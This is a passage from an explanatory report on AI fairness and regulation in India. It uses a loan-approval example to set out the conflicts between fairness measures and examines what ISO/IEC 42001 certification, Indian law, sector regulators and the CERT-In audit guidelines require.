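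A fourth measure gives yet another answer. The model approves 60 of the 280 city applicants who would default (21 per cent), but only 21 of the 248 such villagers (8 per cent). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why, using an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017. In the terms of this example:

> Share of bad borrowers approved = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − r) ÷ r × s

Here p is the share of applicants who would repay, r is the share of approved loans repaid, and s is the share of good borrowers approved. If r and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too. Better programming cannot remove this conflict. A model can satisfy all three measures at once only if it is perfect or the groups have equal repayment rates.

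The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it had labelled as high-risk 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who did not. The developer replied, also correctly, that similar proportions of the high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

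The lender could equalise approval rates by approving 90 more villagers, but only 63 of the 290 it refused would repay. Even if the model found all 63, the repayment rate on village loans would fall from 90 to 84 per cent, and if it chose at random, the rate would fall to about 70 per cent. Some of the new borrowers would end up with debts they could not pay. The lender could instead refuse 180 more people in cities, but that would not help villagers.

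In practice, the lender does not know which refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and track their repayments. The repayment data may also reflect past unfairness. If farmers defaulted because the lender demanded monthly instalments from people paid at harvest, the model's predictions reflect the repayment schedule as much as the farmers' reliability. Changing that schedule could then improve fairness more than changing the model.

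Application forms include village addresses but usually not caste, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that no Indian statute permits private companies to collect caste data for testing bias. A lender could ask for it with consent, but applicants may reasonably fear that the answer will count against them. It would be safer for an outside researcher to run a voluntary survey and keep the answers from lending staff.

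### What ISO/IEC 42001 would require of the lender

Certification would require the lender to have a process for finding and dealing with problems like this one, but it would not specify which approval ratio is acceptable or whether to use a ratio at all.

| Subject | What the lender must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set out in writing what the management system covers | Where to draw the boundary |
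| People affected | Assess the effects on individuals, groups and society | Which groups to compare |
| Risk | Assess risks and plan how to treat them | How large a gap it will tolerate |
| Controls | Justify including or excluding each control | Which controls its risks call for |
| Performance | Monitor results, audit itself and report to management | Which fairness measure to use, and the target |
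| Problems | Correct failures to meet requirements and address their causes | Whether an approval ratio of 0.70 counts as a failure |

An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, such as data, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. ISO/IEC allow organisations to leave some out and add their own. Organisations record these choices in a "statement of applicability", which a business partner should ask to see along with the certificate. The scope matters just as much, because a management system may cover only part of an organisation. A bank's certificate might cover its customer-service chatbot but not its loan model.

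If the certificate covers the model, the lender could calculate the ratio of 0.70, record its view that different repayment rates explain it, and probably keep its certificate. An auditor might question the reasoning or find that nobody had checked the repayment data. But the standard sets no figure that would let the auditor overrule a properly documented decision. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* states more generally that context, contracts or the law must define unacceptable risk.

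### What Indian law and regulators supply

Indian law provides little of that definition for a private lender. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no fairness provision. It will require lenders to tell applicants what data they collect and why, and to give them, on request, a summary of that data and how it is processed. It will not give refused applicants a right to an explanation of the decision. Companies that the government designates as "significant" data fiduciaries will also have to check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights, which could include checking for bias. Most small lenders would fall outside that group.

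The equality guarantees in Articles 14 and 15 of the Constitution mainly bind the state. A villager refused a loan by a public-sector bank might be able to rely on them, but this would be much harder if the lender were a private app.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 don't fill the gap either. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) classes them as an advisory mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" instruments, which build legal duties into technology. The IT ministry included common standards and changes to the law in the guidelines' medium-term action plan. Standards will therefore have an important role later, but a lender cannot breach the guidelines today by ignoring ISO/IEC 42001.

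Sector regulators have gone further, though unevenly. The tracker, last updated on 1 July 2026, describes these instruments:

- **Lenders.** A Reserve Bank of India report of August 2025 sets out seven principles, including fairness and explainability, and 26 recommendations. It is guidance, so a lender should check for binding directions issued since.
- **Brokers and other securities firms.** Since February 2025, regulations from the Securities and Exchange Board of India have made firms responsible for the consequences of any AI output they rely on, whether they built the tool or bought it. A supplier's certificate would not shift that responsibility.
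- **Recruiters.** An IT ministry advisory of March 2024 asked online platforms to make sure their systems do not permit bias or discrimination. It could apply to a job site, but hardly to an employer using its own software.
- **Courts.** Draft Supreme Court regulations of June 2026 would ban AI from deciding cases and from scoring the risk of defendants who seek bail. For every AI system that courts do use, the draft requires technical and ethical impact assessments, controlled tests and annual audits, as well as AI registers and incident databases.

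The draft court rules are the most useful model here because they list specific uses that are unacceptable however well documented, which no management system standard does. The draft would forbid a COMPAS-style tool, so a court considering one would not need to choose between fairness measures.

### CERT-In's AI audit guidelines

CERT-In issued guidelines for AI security audits on 4 November 2026. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that organisations must classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The risk level depends on factors such as how independently the system makes decisions, how sensitive its data is and whether the organisation can reverse any damage. This level determines how deep, frequent and independent the audits should be.

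The security audits cover nine domains for every class, including bias and fairness, so the loan model's approval ratio could come up in one. A model that automatically refuses applicants using their bank records would probably fall into one of the upper classes. If it only sorted applications for a loan officer to read, the lender could argue for a lower class.

It is unclear whether CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines are mandatory. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), they do not specify the legal provision behind them, the date they take effect or the consequences of ignoring them. Yet CERT-In emphasised that small firms and start-ups are not exempt from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems.

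The legal provision matters because CERT-In has two powers under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which the Indian law firm JSA (2026) outlines. It issues guidelines and advisories under subsection (4)(e) and can give directions under subsection (6). Disobeying a direction is an offence. CERT-In was clearer about its authority in its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), which another firm, King Stubb & Kasiva, describes as issued under section 70B. The IT ministry, CERT-In's parent, has also proposed rules that would require its own advisories to online platforms to state their legal basis.

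The new document's six-hour reporting and 180-day log rules bind companies anyway, because they repeat CERT-In's April 2022 directions, which already cover attacks on AI systems. A lender should treat both rules as law. It makes sense to follow the risk classes and the nine domains where the cost is modest, since a regulator or a court might later use them to judge whether the lender took reasonable care. The six-hour deadline would not apply to an unfair approval ratio, which is not by itself a cyber incident.

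### The delayed consultation paper

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised on 8 October 2026 to publish a draft consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that the draft's subjects would include safety, security, skills and limits on harm. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government had seen no need for such a law months earlier.

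The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent advances in AI. Readers therefore cannot check the paper for references to Indian Standards, and any claim that the coming law will require ISO/IEC 42001 is a guess.

The guess is plausible. Vaishnaw said in October that industry would have to do most of the regulating, and certifiable standards are an obvious tool for that. He also announced that only companies on an approved list could bid for government AI projects. The ministry has required ISO certificates for its similar list of cloud providers, so it could easily ask AI suppliers for one too. If it does, many companies will in practice need the certificate, even without a general law.

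### Do process standards improve conduct?

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that many AI failures begin because nobody is responsible for checking for problems. For example, a lender might never compare approval rates between villages and cities. A management system would require it to assess the effects on groups of people, make someone responsible for the result and review the subject regularly.

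Amazon's recruitment tool illustrates the value of checking AI systems for bias. Between 2014 and 2017, the company developed a model to rate CVs for technical jobs, using ten years of its own hiring records. The model marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon removed the gendered terms, found that the model had picked up other clues to an applicant's sex, and abandoned it. A recruiter with no duty to check for remaining bias might have stopped after removing the terms.

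Organisations adopting the standard can also build on their existing systems. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK introduced it for an in-house AI assistant. The company mapped the requirements onto its information security system, extended its routine risk assessments to AI, and set up performance measures and regular staff interviews. These changes plausibly improved its habits, but the company is describing its own work and reports only procedures, without results for the people affected. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research by Biroğul and others suggesting that adoption can improve ethical governance, but notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures or method for scoring a system's risk.

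Critics reply that a certificate may prove only good record-keeping. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes that an audit against the standard judges the organisation and does not certify that any deployed system is safe or secure. It proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to each audit finding, and tests the idea on a documented Cruise robotaxi incident. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act. To examine one system, it uses a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that takes an assessor through the system's technical properties step by step.

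India's Aadhaar identity system shows that a safeguard on paper may not protect people in practice. In 2018 the government assured the Supreme Court that nobody would lose a benefit because Aadhaar failed to recognise them, since officials had procedures for exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises field surveys in Jharkhand and Rajasthan that found failures in between a tenth and a third of transactions at ration shops. Manual labourers with worn fingerprints, older people and disabled people suffered most. An annual audit under ISO/IEC 42001, which did not exist then, might have exposed the problem, but not if the auditor had read only the exceptions procedure.

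Evidence from adopters cannot yet settle the argument. *LAAF* (2026) calls it thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Companies certified in 2024 will not finish their first three-year cycle until 2027. Even then, simply comparing certified and uncertified lenders would mislead, since careful lenders are probably more likely to seek a certificate. It would be more informative to follow the same lenders' approval ratios, complaints and corrected decisions from before certification to several years after.

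Meanwhile, the critics have the better of the argument about what a certificate proves, and the supporters are probably right that the process is worth having. A lender buying a model should ask for the certificate and for results. The contract could say:

> Each quarter, the supplier will use the lender's records to report applications, approvals and repayments for every agreed group. If any group's approval rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, the supplier will explain the gap within 30 days, and the lender will record whether it will change, suspend or keep the model, and why.

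The 80 per cent threshold only triggers an investigation. The example model would trigger one in its first quarter, and the lender might well accept differing repayment rates as the explanation. The lender would then have to decide whether to offer villagers a loan with instalments due after the harvest.
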